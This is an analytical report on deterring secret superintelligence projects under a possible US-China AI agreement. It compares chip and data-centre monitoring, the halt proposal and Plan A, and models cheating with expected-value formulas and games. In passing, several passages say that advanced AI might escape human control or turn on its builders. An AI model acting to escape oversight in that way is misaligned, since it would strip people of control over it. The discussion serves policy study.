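# Deterring Secret AI Projects Under an International Agreement: Detection, Outpacing and Trust

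## What is a covert AI project, and what would an agreement ask of each side?

A covert AI project is AI development that a party to an international agreement hides because the work breaks the agreement's limits. No such agreement exists yet. The idea comes from researchers who want the United States and China, where most frontier AI is developed, to slow or stop the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They fear that such a system could escape human control or give overwhelming power to the few people who direct it.

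Neither country can solve that problem by holding back alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. So the two countries would have to limit themselves together, and each would then have to worry about what the other was doing in secret.

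### What an inspector can count

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on enormous amounts of data. Training requires specialised chips, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a working model), data, and skilled people. An agreement could in principle limit any of these, but most are easy to hide. An algorithm can fit in a few pages or in somebody's head, and data can be copied onto a disk. Researchers are harder to hide because colleagues notice when they stop publishing, but a few hundred of them still fit in one office building.

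Chips are bulky and costly, they leave a paper trail, and very few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues rest much of their case for verification on the fact that frontier AI development needs thousands of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Inspectors in those factories could trace each new chip to its buyer. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that need entire power plants' worth of electricity, and satellites can photograph those. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one of several tools for monitoring future AI agreements. Because chips differ a lot in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e),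 where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

This works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Algorithms improve every year, so reaching a given level of ability takes less and less hardware. Alexander argues that once a university-sized cluster is enough to build dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can hold, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

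A covert project could run in an undeclared building, on chips the inspectors never recorded, or inside a declared data centre under a false description. In an open breakout, by contrast, the state expels the inspectors and uses its declared, monitored chips for forbidden work. Breakout gives it nearly all of the country's computing power, but the other side finds out almost at once. A covert project has only the computing power its government managed to hide, though it may run for years before anybody notices. How long it stays hidden depends on the detection rate, the chance per year that the other side discovers a running covert project.

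### Two proposals

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a halt agreement, which would stop the development of more capable AI until someone can do it safely. That might take decades. A coalition led by the US and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would prohibit training it again. People could keep using today's AI. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and check what they are doing. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would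 use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions. The MIRI team concedes that the political will for any of this does not exist yet.

Plan A, the agreement at the centre of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, slows AI down without stopping it. A group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also trace the old ones, all but about 1.5 per cent by the group's estimate, and put them into declared data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. Companies can still train and sell AI there, but they have to open up their research and stay under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that AI projects should "basically publish everything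 about how they train AI models", while customers' conversations stay private. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts across fields. Those systems then help work out how to make smarter AI safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

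Cheating threatens the two schemes in different ways. Under the halt agreement, lawful developers stop advancing, so a secret project that makes even slow progress has no lawful competitor ahead of it and extends its lead every year it survives. Even a small project could break the rules. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the prohibited level in about 29 days. A training run of that size would be a violation, though it is a long way from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low partly because nobody knows exactly how much training a dangerous system would take.

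Under Plan A, a hidden project starts behind the lawful ones and has to overtake them. The fear is that it could do so through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build better versions of themselves. Lawful projects would have to stop at the ceiling, so a hidden project that ignored it could get through the loop first, and its owner might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take a project running on leftover chips more than a decade.

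One critic of Plan A's openness argued, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that researchers who publish freely will probably find and give away an algorithm so efficient that limits on big data centres no longer matter. The critic would rather confine advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, and permanently station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant answered that both governments would then have the efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Secrecy towards the public does keep the algorithm from small groups, but it doesn't stop the two governments, which are best placed to cheat, from using it.

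### Why a state that signed in good faith might still cheat

The US and China would both have decent reasons to sign an agreement in good faith. The US cannot slow down alone without losing its lead, and China, as Alexander points out, is behind, so an enforced tie would benefit it. After signing, though, each would be tempted to cheat.

One reason to cheat is that, if superintelligence brings a lasting military and economic advantage, the best time to build it is when your rival has agreed not to. How tempting this is depends on whether a government believes it could control the superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that, under current conditions, advanced AI systems would turn on the people who built them, and a leader who agrees has little reason to want to be first. A leader who signed mainly to avoid losing a race may still be tempted. The participant who answered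 the critic said that refusing to build superintelligence when the other side could be building it in secret takes "a significantly higher bar" of conviction than joining a mutual agreement does.

A government that would otherwise comply indefinitely may still start a secret project out of fear that the other side already has one. This suspicion is hard to dispel, because inspectors can show that a particular building contains no secret project but can never quite show that there is no other building. Each side also knows that the other reasons this way. This is why Scher and colleagues treat assurance against secret projects as a key aim of their agreement and want the US and China each to run independent checks instead of trusting a shared inspectorate alone.

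A country might also want a covert project as insurance, because agreements can end. Alexander's examples are New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which lapsed in 2026 after a suspension in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by this account barely lasted two years. A cautious defence ministry might want to keep a small team and some hidden chips in reserve in case the agreement fails, with no plan to use them before then. Countries that cooperate closely can still want to hedge. Kokotajlo mentions that the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, while the two countries were wartime allies.

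A secret project built as a hedge looks the same from the outside as one built to gain dominance. A state that finds a hidden cluster sees chips, cooling equipment and a broken promise, and it will probably not believe that the project was only a hedge. So an agreement has to deter governments that are frightened or prudent as well as those that are ambitious, and what deters one may not deter another. Proof that a secret project could never win would deter a government that wants to be first, but it might do much less to deter one that only wants a fallback.

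### Denial and punishment

Scholars of nuclear strategy distinguish two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a burglar leaves a house alone because the safe is too strong. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm to whoever attempts the act, even if the attempt succeeds, as when a burglar could open the safe but stays away because he expects to go to prison.

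Outpacing means keeping lawful projects so far ahead of any hidden one that finishing it would bring no decisive advantage. This is deterrence by denial, and it works even if the covert project is completed without being discovered. Detection can deter by denial too, if the other side finds the project early and gets it shut down before the cheating state gains the advantage it wanted. It can also deter by punishment, if discovery brings sanctions or leads the other side to destroy or switch off the cheating state's data centres. Either way, detection deters a state only if it expects its rival to do more than protest.

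Plan A can rely on detecting covert projects and also on outpacing them, because its lawful projects keep advancing. The halt agreement gives up outpacing by design, so it has to rely on finding covert projects and acting against them. Its draft lists sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of superintelligence development as responses.

### Where diplomacy stands at the end of 2026

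So far the two governments have only talked. They held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, but Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had passed without another meeting.

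In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The dialogue is called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

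Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global rules that could stifle the technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This was the most definite result, but neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

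None of this limits what either country may develop, and American chip policy still aims to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

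## What makes cheating a bad bet for a single state?

A government tempted to break an agreement it has signed must weigh how long the hidden work would take, how likely the other side is to find it in that time, and what it would gain by succeeding or lose by being caught. Economists have treated ordinary crime this way for decades. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) is higher than what the person could get by spending the time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else but stand to gain and lose different things.

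The illustrative calculation below, made for this report, applies this reasoning to one state and one covert project. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The calculation

In this model, complying with the agreement has a value of 0, and every gain or loss is relative to that. The covert project takes T years, and while it runs, the other side discovers it at a constant rate r per year. The probability that it finishes undetected is the product of its chances of staying hidden through each successive month, which equals e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A rate of 0.2 gives roughly an 18 per cent chance of discovery in any one year.

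If the project finishes, it is decisive with probability q, and the state gains G. Otherwise lawful projects have already overtaken it, and the state has lost k, the cost of the project. If the other side finds the project first, the state loses P, which covers sanctions, sabotage and the loss of whatever the agreement was giving it. P is what the cheat expects to suffer, and whether the other side would really impose it is a separate question. The expected value of cheating is then

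e^(−rT) × [qG − (1 − q)k] − (1 − e^(−rT)) × P

Complying is the better choice when this is below zero. Dividing through by e^(−rT) and moving the penalty to the other side gives the compliance condition:

qG − (1 − q)k < (e^(rT) − 1)P

The left side is the average value of a finished project. The right side is the penalty multiplied by the odds of discovery, which are the chance that the other party finds the project divided by the chance that it doesn't.

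Take r = 0.2 and let the project cost nothing (k = 0), which favours the cheat. The agreement deters the project as long as G stays below these limits:

| Length of project | Chance of finishing unseen | Limit on G if finishing always wins (q = 1) | Limit on G if finishing wins a quarter of the time (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% | 0.49P | 2.0P |
| 10 years | 14% | 6.4P | 25.6P |

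If two years of hidden work would guarantee victory, a government would cheat even if it valued victory at only half the penalty for being discovered. If the work takes ten years and has only a one-in-four chance of winning, the government would cheat only if it valued victory at more than 25 times the penalty. The ten-year case is somewhat relevant to real proposals, since Astral Codex Ten gives "somewhere north of a decade" for a project running on the chips that Plan A's inspectors fail to find. The cost of the project itself, k, hardly matters. Raising it from zero to a tenth of the penalty, P, moves the 2.0P limit to about 2.3P and the 25.6P limit to 25.9P.

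Suppose the other side would only protest, so that P is zero. If k is also zero, the right side of the condition is zero, and any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, however good the inspectors are. A low chance of success is therefore not enough to deter cheating. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at under 10 per cent, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting. That follows only if the prize is small enough. At a 10 per cent chance of success, with a loss of P for every failure, a government should still try if it values victory at more than nine times P. The 10 per cent figure is also a modelling judgement. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

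### Why slowing a hidden project helps twice

Stretching the project from two years to ten multiplies the limit on G by 13, and cutting the chance that a finished project is decisive from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the limit by 4. The two changes together raise it 52-fold, while doubling the penalty only doubles it.

Under Plan A, the two effects combine. Each extra year that a hidden project needs gives inspectors more time to find it. It also lowers the value of finishing, because lawful projects keep advancing and have more time to pull ahead. The risk of detection slows the project further, since a team that fears discovery will scatter its chips, recruit fewer people and tell each of them less.

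Under a halt agreement, delay helps in only one way, because lawful AI stands still and q stays close to 1 however long the project takes. However, a halt also tries to stop the research that would make a hidden project faster, while Plan A publishes research that anyone with a secret data centre can use. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expects the stock of unmonitored chips to shrink under a halt as chips burn out and inspectors find more of them. Plan A therefore probably has a lower q but a somewhat shorter T, and which scheme deters better depends on the size of each effect.

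A cheating state can also choose the size of its project. Suppose that doubling the number of hidden chips halves the time needed but also doubles the detection rate. A ten-year project at r = 0.2 becomes a five-year project at r = 0.4. The chance of finishing unseen is still 14 per cent, because it depends only on the product of r and T. But the faster project has less time to fall behind. If its chance of being decisive is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the limit on G drops from 25.6P to 12.8P, and the state will prefer the bigger project. To discourage bigger projects, the detection rate has to rise faster than the project's speed.

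The condition is most fragile if T turns out much shorter than everyone assumed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that even a tenfold speedup in research from an intelligence explosion could compress a decade of development into a year. The paper is not describing a hidden project, which would have only leftover chips and could run far fewer AI systems. But if a similar speedup cut such a project from ten years to one, the limit with q = 1 would fall from 6.4P to 0.22P.

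### The risk of losing control

So far G has stood for the value of winning, as if a state that builds superintelligence first can be sure of commanding it. Suppose instead that the state gains V if it keeps control of the system and suffers a loss X if it does not. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at c should then reckon that

G = (1 − c)V − cX

Let V be 10P and X be 50P, since losing control could destroy the state and kill everyone in it. A leader who thinks the risk is 1 per cent gets a G of 9.4P. At 10 per cent G is 4P, and at 20 per cent it is −2P. The limit for the ten-year project that always wins if it finishes was 6.4P, so the agreement deters the leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent but not the one who puts it at 1 per cent. The leader who puts it at 20 per cent would not want the finished system even with no chance of being caught. For a two-year project the limit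 is only 0.49P, so the agreement no longer deters the leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent.

A leader who doubts the danger is therefore harder to deter. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the more a leader expects AI to bring a decisive advantage, the more seriously the leader should take the risk of losing control of it. An AI that gives its owner such an advantage over every other military and every other advanced AI probably has to improve extremely fast, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. They don't quantify this risk. They add that the few people who control such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. They are concerned about American democracy, but a dictator has at least as much reason to hesitate before giving a secret team that power.

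Frightened officials may accept the risk anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By contrast, they note that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their view is a judgement about how people behave in a race, based on Cold War attitudes, and the leaders who face this choice may be more or less cautious.

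Fear of losing control may also fade over the life of an agreement. Both proposals aim to buy time for making AI safe, and under Plan A much of the resulting research would be public, so a covert project could use it too. If better methods cut the perceived risk from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, G in the example above would rise from −2P to 9.4P, and a government that previously had no reason to cheat would need strong deterrence. If an agreement succeeds in making AI safer, detection or outpacing therefore has to make up for the lost fear.

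One government's fear of superintelligence also affects whether cheating makes sense for its rival. The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone to go to extreme lengths to prevent it, including destroying another country's AI infrastructure. If a state considering cheating believes its rival's leaders would react this way, its P goes up, even if it thinks their fears are nonsense.

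### Unlimited prizes and expected defeats

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. If a government would accept any loss to gain a monopoly, G is infinite, and no finite penalty deters it as long as q is above zero.

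A government that places a very large but finite value on victory can still be deterred, because the project's length appears in the exponent. With r = 0.2 and q = 0.25, deterring a government that values victory at 100P requires a project length of about 16 years. At 1,000P, it requires about 28. A tenfold increase in the prize therefore requires roughly 11 more years of delay, and under Plan A q would probably keep falling during those years.

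Few governments, moreover, seem to treat dominance as worth any sacrifice. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never attacked. One case is limited evidence, but a government willing to sacrifice anything for dominance would presumably have attacked.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from cheating even if the hidden project failed, because signing Plan A would slow America down in any case. But China would get the same slowdown by complying, so it is part of the baseline of 0 and not a gain from cheating. Discovery would probably end the slowdown, which makes P larger. The slowdown is therefore a good reason for China to sign and a reason to be careful afterwards. It does help a cheater in one way, since slower lawful projects are easier to overtake.

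A leader who expects defeat anyway is a more serious problem. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, because that is the smaller risk.

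To put this into the compliance condition, let d be the chance that the rival wins in secret and L the resulting loss. A state that wins first avoids that loss, so the prize grows from G to G + dL. If d is 20 per cent and L is 20P, fear of the rival adds 4P to the prize. That is twice the limit for a two-year project with q = 0.25, so even a state that had no other reason to win would start one. It is still far below the ten-year limit of 25.6P. Pessimism about the agreement also weakens the penalty, because part of P is the loss of the agreement, which matters little to a leader who expects it to collapse next year anyway.

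### When hiding gets easier

A cheating state can learn to hide its project better, so the detection rate may fall over time. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and halves every three years. A ten-year project then has a 46 per cent chance of finishing undetected, compared with 14 per cent at a constant rate of 0.2, and the limit on G with q = 1 falls from 6.4P to 1.2P. Delaying the project further adds little deterrence. Even if it took a century, the limit would never rise above 1.4P, because almost all the risk of discovery comes in the early years. If detection rates fell this way, deterrence would have to come mostly from outpacing.

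The rate could just as well rise. Inspectors learn too, and the post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that governments would spend billions on better verification if existing measures proved too weak. A state planning a ten-year project has to guess which side will improve faster, and it is hard to be confident in that guess.

The condition also applies only to the decision to start. A government eight years into a ten-year project has only two more years of exposure, for which the limit with q = 1 is 0.49P. Stopping would not undo the offence, since the other side might still find the evidence. A cautious defence ministry that keeps a small hidden team as insurance may not intend to finish when it begins, but the temptation to finish grows as the team gets closer.

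### What the cheat believes about the odds

Every quantity in the condition is the potential cheat's own estimate. If the true detection rate is 0.2 but a leader thinks it is 0.05, the leader will estimate a 61 per cent chance of hiding a ten-year project, when the real chance is 14 per cent. The leader will then cheat if victory seems worth more than 0.65P, rather than 6.4P, the threshold at the true rate. A leader who values victory at 2P will therefore cheat, even though inspectors will probably catch the project.

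Uncertainty about the detection rate also weakens deterrence, even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose officials think the annual detection rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of finishing a ten-year project unseen rises to 32 per cent, because weak inspectors would miss it more often than not. The limit with q = 1 drops to 2.1P. After five years without discovery, the same officials should conclude that weak inspection is more likely and revise their average to about 0.10. Research on criminals is consistent with this. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes the criminologist Daniel Nagin's finding that people's sense of the risk depends on their own success or failure at avoiding capture.

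In Becker's model, certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable for an offender who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average outcome. Doubling the chance of conviction and halving the penalty leaves the temptation the same. Certainty matters more only if offenders like taking risks. Since police cost money, Becker noted that the cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk would be a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous penalty. An AI agreement with few inspectors and a threat of very severe punishment would follow the same logic.

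But Becker's convicted offender keeps the proceeds of the crime, less the penalty. A state whose secret project ends on discovery also loses the prize, so raising the chance of discovery deters it more than raising the penalty by the same proportion, even if the state is indifferent to risk. Raising the overall chance of discovery by one per cent of its value raises the tolerable prize by about 1.5 per cent for the two-year project and about 7.9 per cent for the ten-year project. Raising the penalty, P, by one per cent raises the tolerable prize by one per cent in both cases.

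In ordinary crime, too, the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment, according to Nagin's review, *Deterrence*. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says that even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. But it also quotes Nagin's warning that deterrent effects range "from none to seemingly very large". The psychologist Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that perceived certainty matters most, but reports that researchers see deterrence as a costly way to get minor gains in compliance.

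These crimes differ greatly from a government's decision to hide a data centre. Police deal with thousands of burglaries, so burglars can learn something about the odds of being caught from their own experience and other people's arrests. Nobody has ever run a covert superintelligence project under an agreement, so governments have no comparable record to learn from. A court can enforce its sentence on a burglar, but a rival state may prefer to avoid confronting a government it catches cheating. On the other hand, a government has intelligence agencies and time to think, so it may estimate its chances better than a teenager stealing a car does.

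The criminological evidence suggests that a state that is good at finding covert projects deters them only if its rival knows how good it is. Revealing how it finds them would be the most convincing proof, but would also teach the rival what to hide.

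## When do both sides prefer to comply at the same time?

An agreement can sustain itself only if each government prefers to comply as long as the other does. Mutual compliance is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by breaking the agreement alone. The single-state condition treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation at the same time. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and there can be more than one equilibrium.

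### How detection changes the game

Suppose the United States and China each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or run a covert project. The table shows invented payoffs for one country, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 2 |

A government that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival complies, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival cheats. Each government therefore does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 2, though both would get 4 if they complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cheating is its only equilibrium.

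Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a side that cheats alone, and that a side they catch gets 1 instead of 5. The average payoff from cheating alone is then 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. Complying when the other side complies still gives 4, so each side prefers to comply if the other does once d exceeds 1/4. Here d is the chance of discovery over the whole life of the project. At the detection rate of 0.2 a year used earlier, that chance passes 1/4 once a project has run for about 17 months.

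But the right-hand column of the table has not changed. A government that expects its rival to cheat still gets 2 by cheating and 0 by complying, so mutual cheating remains an equilibrium. Detection has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to comply if the other complies and to cheat if the other cheats. This game is also called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each may leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the others will stay.

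A government does better by complying only if it is confident enough that its rival will comply too. Suppose inspectors catch half of the governments that cheat alone, so that cheating alone is worth 3, and let p be the probability that the rival complies. Complying is then worth 4p on average, and cheating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Complying is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will comply should therefore cheat, even though it would much rather that both complied.

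Early warning can lower this threshold. The payoff of 0 for complying alone applies to a government that learns of its rival's project too late to do anything. If it finds out in time to restart its own development, it might get 1 instead. The expected payoff from complying is then 4p + (1 − p), and the required confidence drops to 1/2.

| | Cheating alone | Complying alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
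| Inspectors catch half of lone cheats | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| The same, with early warning | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Inspectors catch every lone cheat | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| The same, with early warning | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Even with perfect detection, a government needs some confidence that the other side will comply. It can do without that confidence only if complying alone gives it more than the 2 it would get by cheating too, because complying is then better whatever the rival does. An agreement could achieve this if cheating were discovered so early that the complier lost almost nothing by waiting.

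Doubts also compound. Suppose a government needs to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will comply, and is 70 per cent sure that the rival wants to. If it also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that even a willing rival will cheat out of fear, it can expect compliance with only 63 per cent probability, so it should cheat. If the rival can guess this, it has more reason to cheat out of fear.

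### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma even before any inspections. They think a race risks war, loss of control and the collapse of the winner's political system, so each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would build it only for fear that the other will. Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to match their argument, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence a state needs, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

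They also suggest that two governments that know each other to be rational might trust each other with little verification, since each would see that the other has no reason to cheat. I don't think this follows from a trust dilemma, because cheating is also the rational response to a rival you expect to cheat. You can know that the other government is rational without knowing which of the two equilibria it expects.

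### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

In an online discussion of Plan A, one commenter thought that neither the US nor China would want a covert project if both were frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement. Another replied that fear doesn't remove the temptation, because each power can always gain an advantage by building an AI somewhat more capable than the two would jointly choose. If they are more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that one.

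A small example supports this reply. Suppose the two governments have set the limit at the point where one further step would do as much harm as good to the two countries combined. A country that secretly takes the step gains 2 in economic benefits and 3 in power at its rival's expense, while the extra danger costs each country 1. The cheat gains 4 overall and its rival loses 4, so their combined gain is zero, yet each would like to take the step. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because a cheat would still get all of the benefits and bear only half of the danger.

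Several formal models reach the same conclusion. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND, starts with a single-round game between the US and China in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down for safety loses security whenever the other doesn't. That result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a catastrophe that ruins both countries. The reason the paper gives is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from AI with the wrong goals is further off.

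Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar point about Plan A without the mathematics. A shared interest in avoiding disaster does not give either country a reason to keep a particular bargain. Both could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds and who gets to inspect military-linked sites.

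### What decides between them

The commenter's argument is strongest for small violations of the limit. But even a small violation has to be hidden and risks the penalty, so the gain may not justify it. A larger violation brings a larger gain, but also puts the cheating country itself in more danger. If the danger grows faster than the gain, a frightened leader will stop somewhere short of superintelligence. So Katzke and Futerman may be right about superintelligence, and the commenter may be right about more modest violations. The hardest violations to deter would then be those large enough to bring an advantage but too small to scare the government committing them.

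The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a similar split between building nuclear weapons and using them. Suppose that building them costs a country 1 and that a country which alone has them can take 2 from its opponent. A country that builds alone then gains 1, while two countries that both build end up in a standoff and lose 1 each, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons against an opponent that can strike back is a stag hunt, under some further assumptions. Superintelligence could resemble either game, depending largely on whether a government thinks it could own such a system without being destroyed by it.

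*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states that each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. C is the loss from that catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

A much simplified model shows how C, the harm from a catastrophe, affects whether states prefer to comply. Suppose two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, with winning worth 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, so each expects 0.5. A state that races alone has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3, and the states then face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to pause if the other does. If C is lower, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If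 the loser still gets 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the threshold falls to about 1.3, because the gap between winning and losing is smaller.

The full model has more outcomes, including one in which each state pauses whatever the other does and another that arises only between unequal states. Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely to be the only equilibrium when the two states are evenly matched. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since a state that sprints may win nothing. RAND, summarising its report on a possible prisoner's dilemma in the AI race, also says that the outcome depends on how leaders weigh the risks against the advantage of being first.

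So the dispute is partly about what leaders believe, and that can change. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite expert statements and polls in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what the few people who would approve a covert project believe. A leader can also share the public's general fear but believe that his own engineers would be careful.

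Another answer in the Plan A discussion was that states sometimes keep their commitments even when it is against their narrow interest. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but treated this as a separate reason to comply, distinct from fear. In the worked example, suppose that breaking its word lowers a government's payoff by 1.5, because it damages its reputation or causes trouble with officials who object. Cheating alone is then worth 3.5 instead of 5, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma even without inspectors. If the loss is above 2, the government complies even if it expects its rival to cheat. I find it plausible that some governments are like this. But a government with scruples and one without would sign the same treaty, and the rival can't easily tell which it is dealing with.

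### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

So far this report has assumed that inspectors catch a fixed share of lone cheats. But the government they work for decides how much effort to put into inspections, and it will put in less if it expects little cheating. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

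In the smallest case, an inspector has one inspection to use in two months. The other side gains 1 if it violates the agreement in a month without an inspection and loses 1 if it violates in the month of the inspection. If the inspector always came in the same month, the other side could safely cheat in the remaining month. In the solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector comes in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. The other side can then expect to gain 1/3 whether it cheats in the first month or waits for the second. Unpredictable timing limits the gain from cheating, but one inspection in two months is not enough to deter it at these payoffs.

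An even simpler game has just one period, in which the two governments choose at the same time. An inspection costs 1 and prevents a harm of 10 if the other side is cheating. The cheat gains 5 if no inspector comes and loses 5 if one does. No pair of definite choices is stable here. If nobody cheats, inspecting is a waste of money, but if nobody inspects, cheating pays, and then inspecting is worthwhile again. In equilibrium each side therefore mixes its choices so that the other has no reason to prefer either option:

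- The inspector comes half the time, since the cheat's expected gain and loss are then equal.
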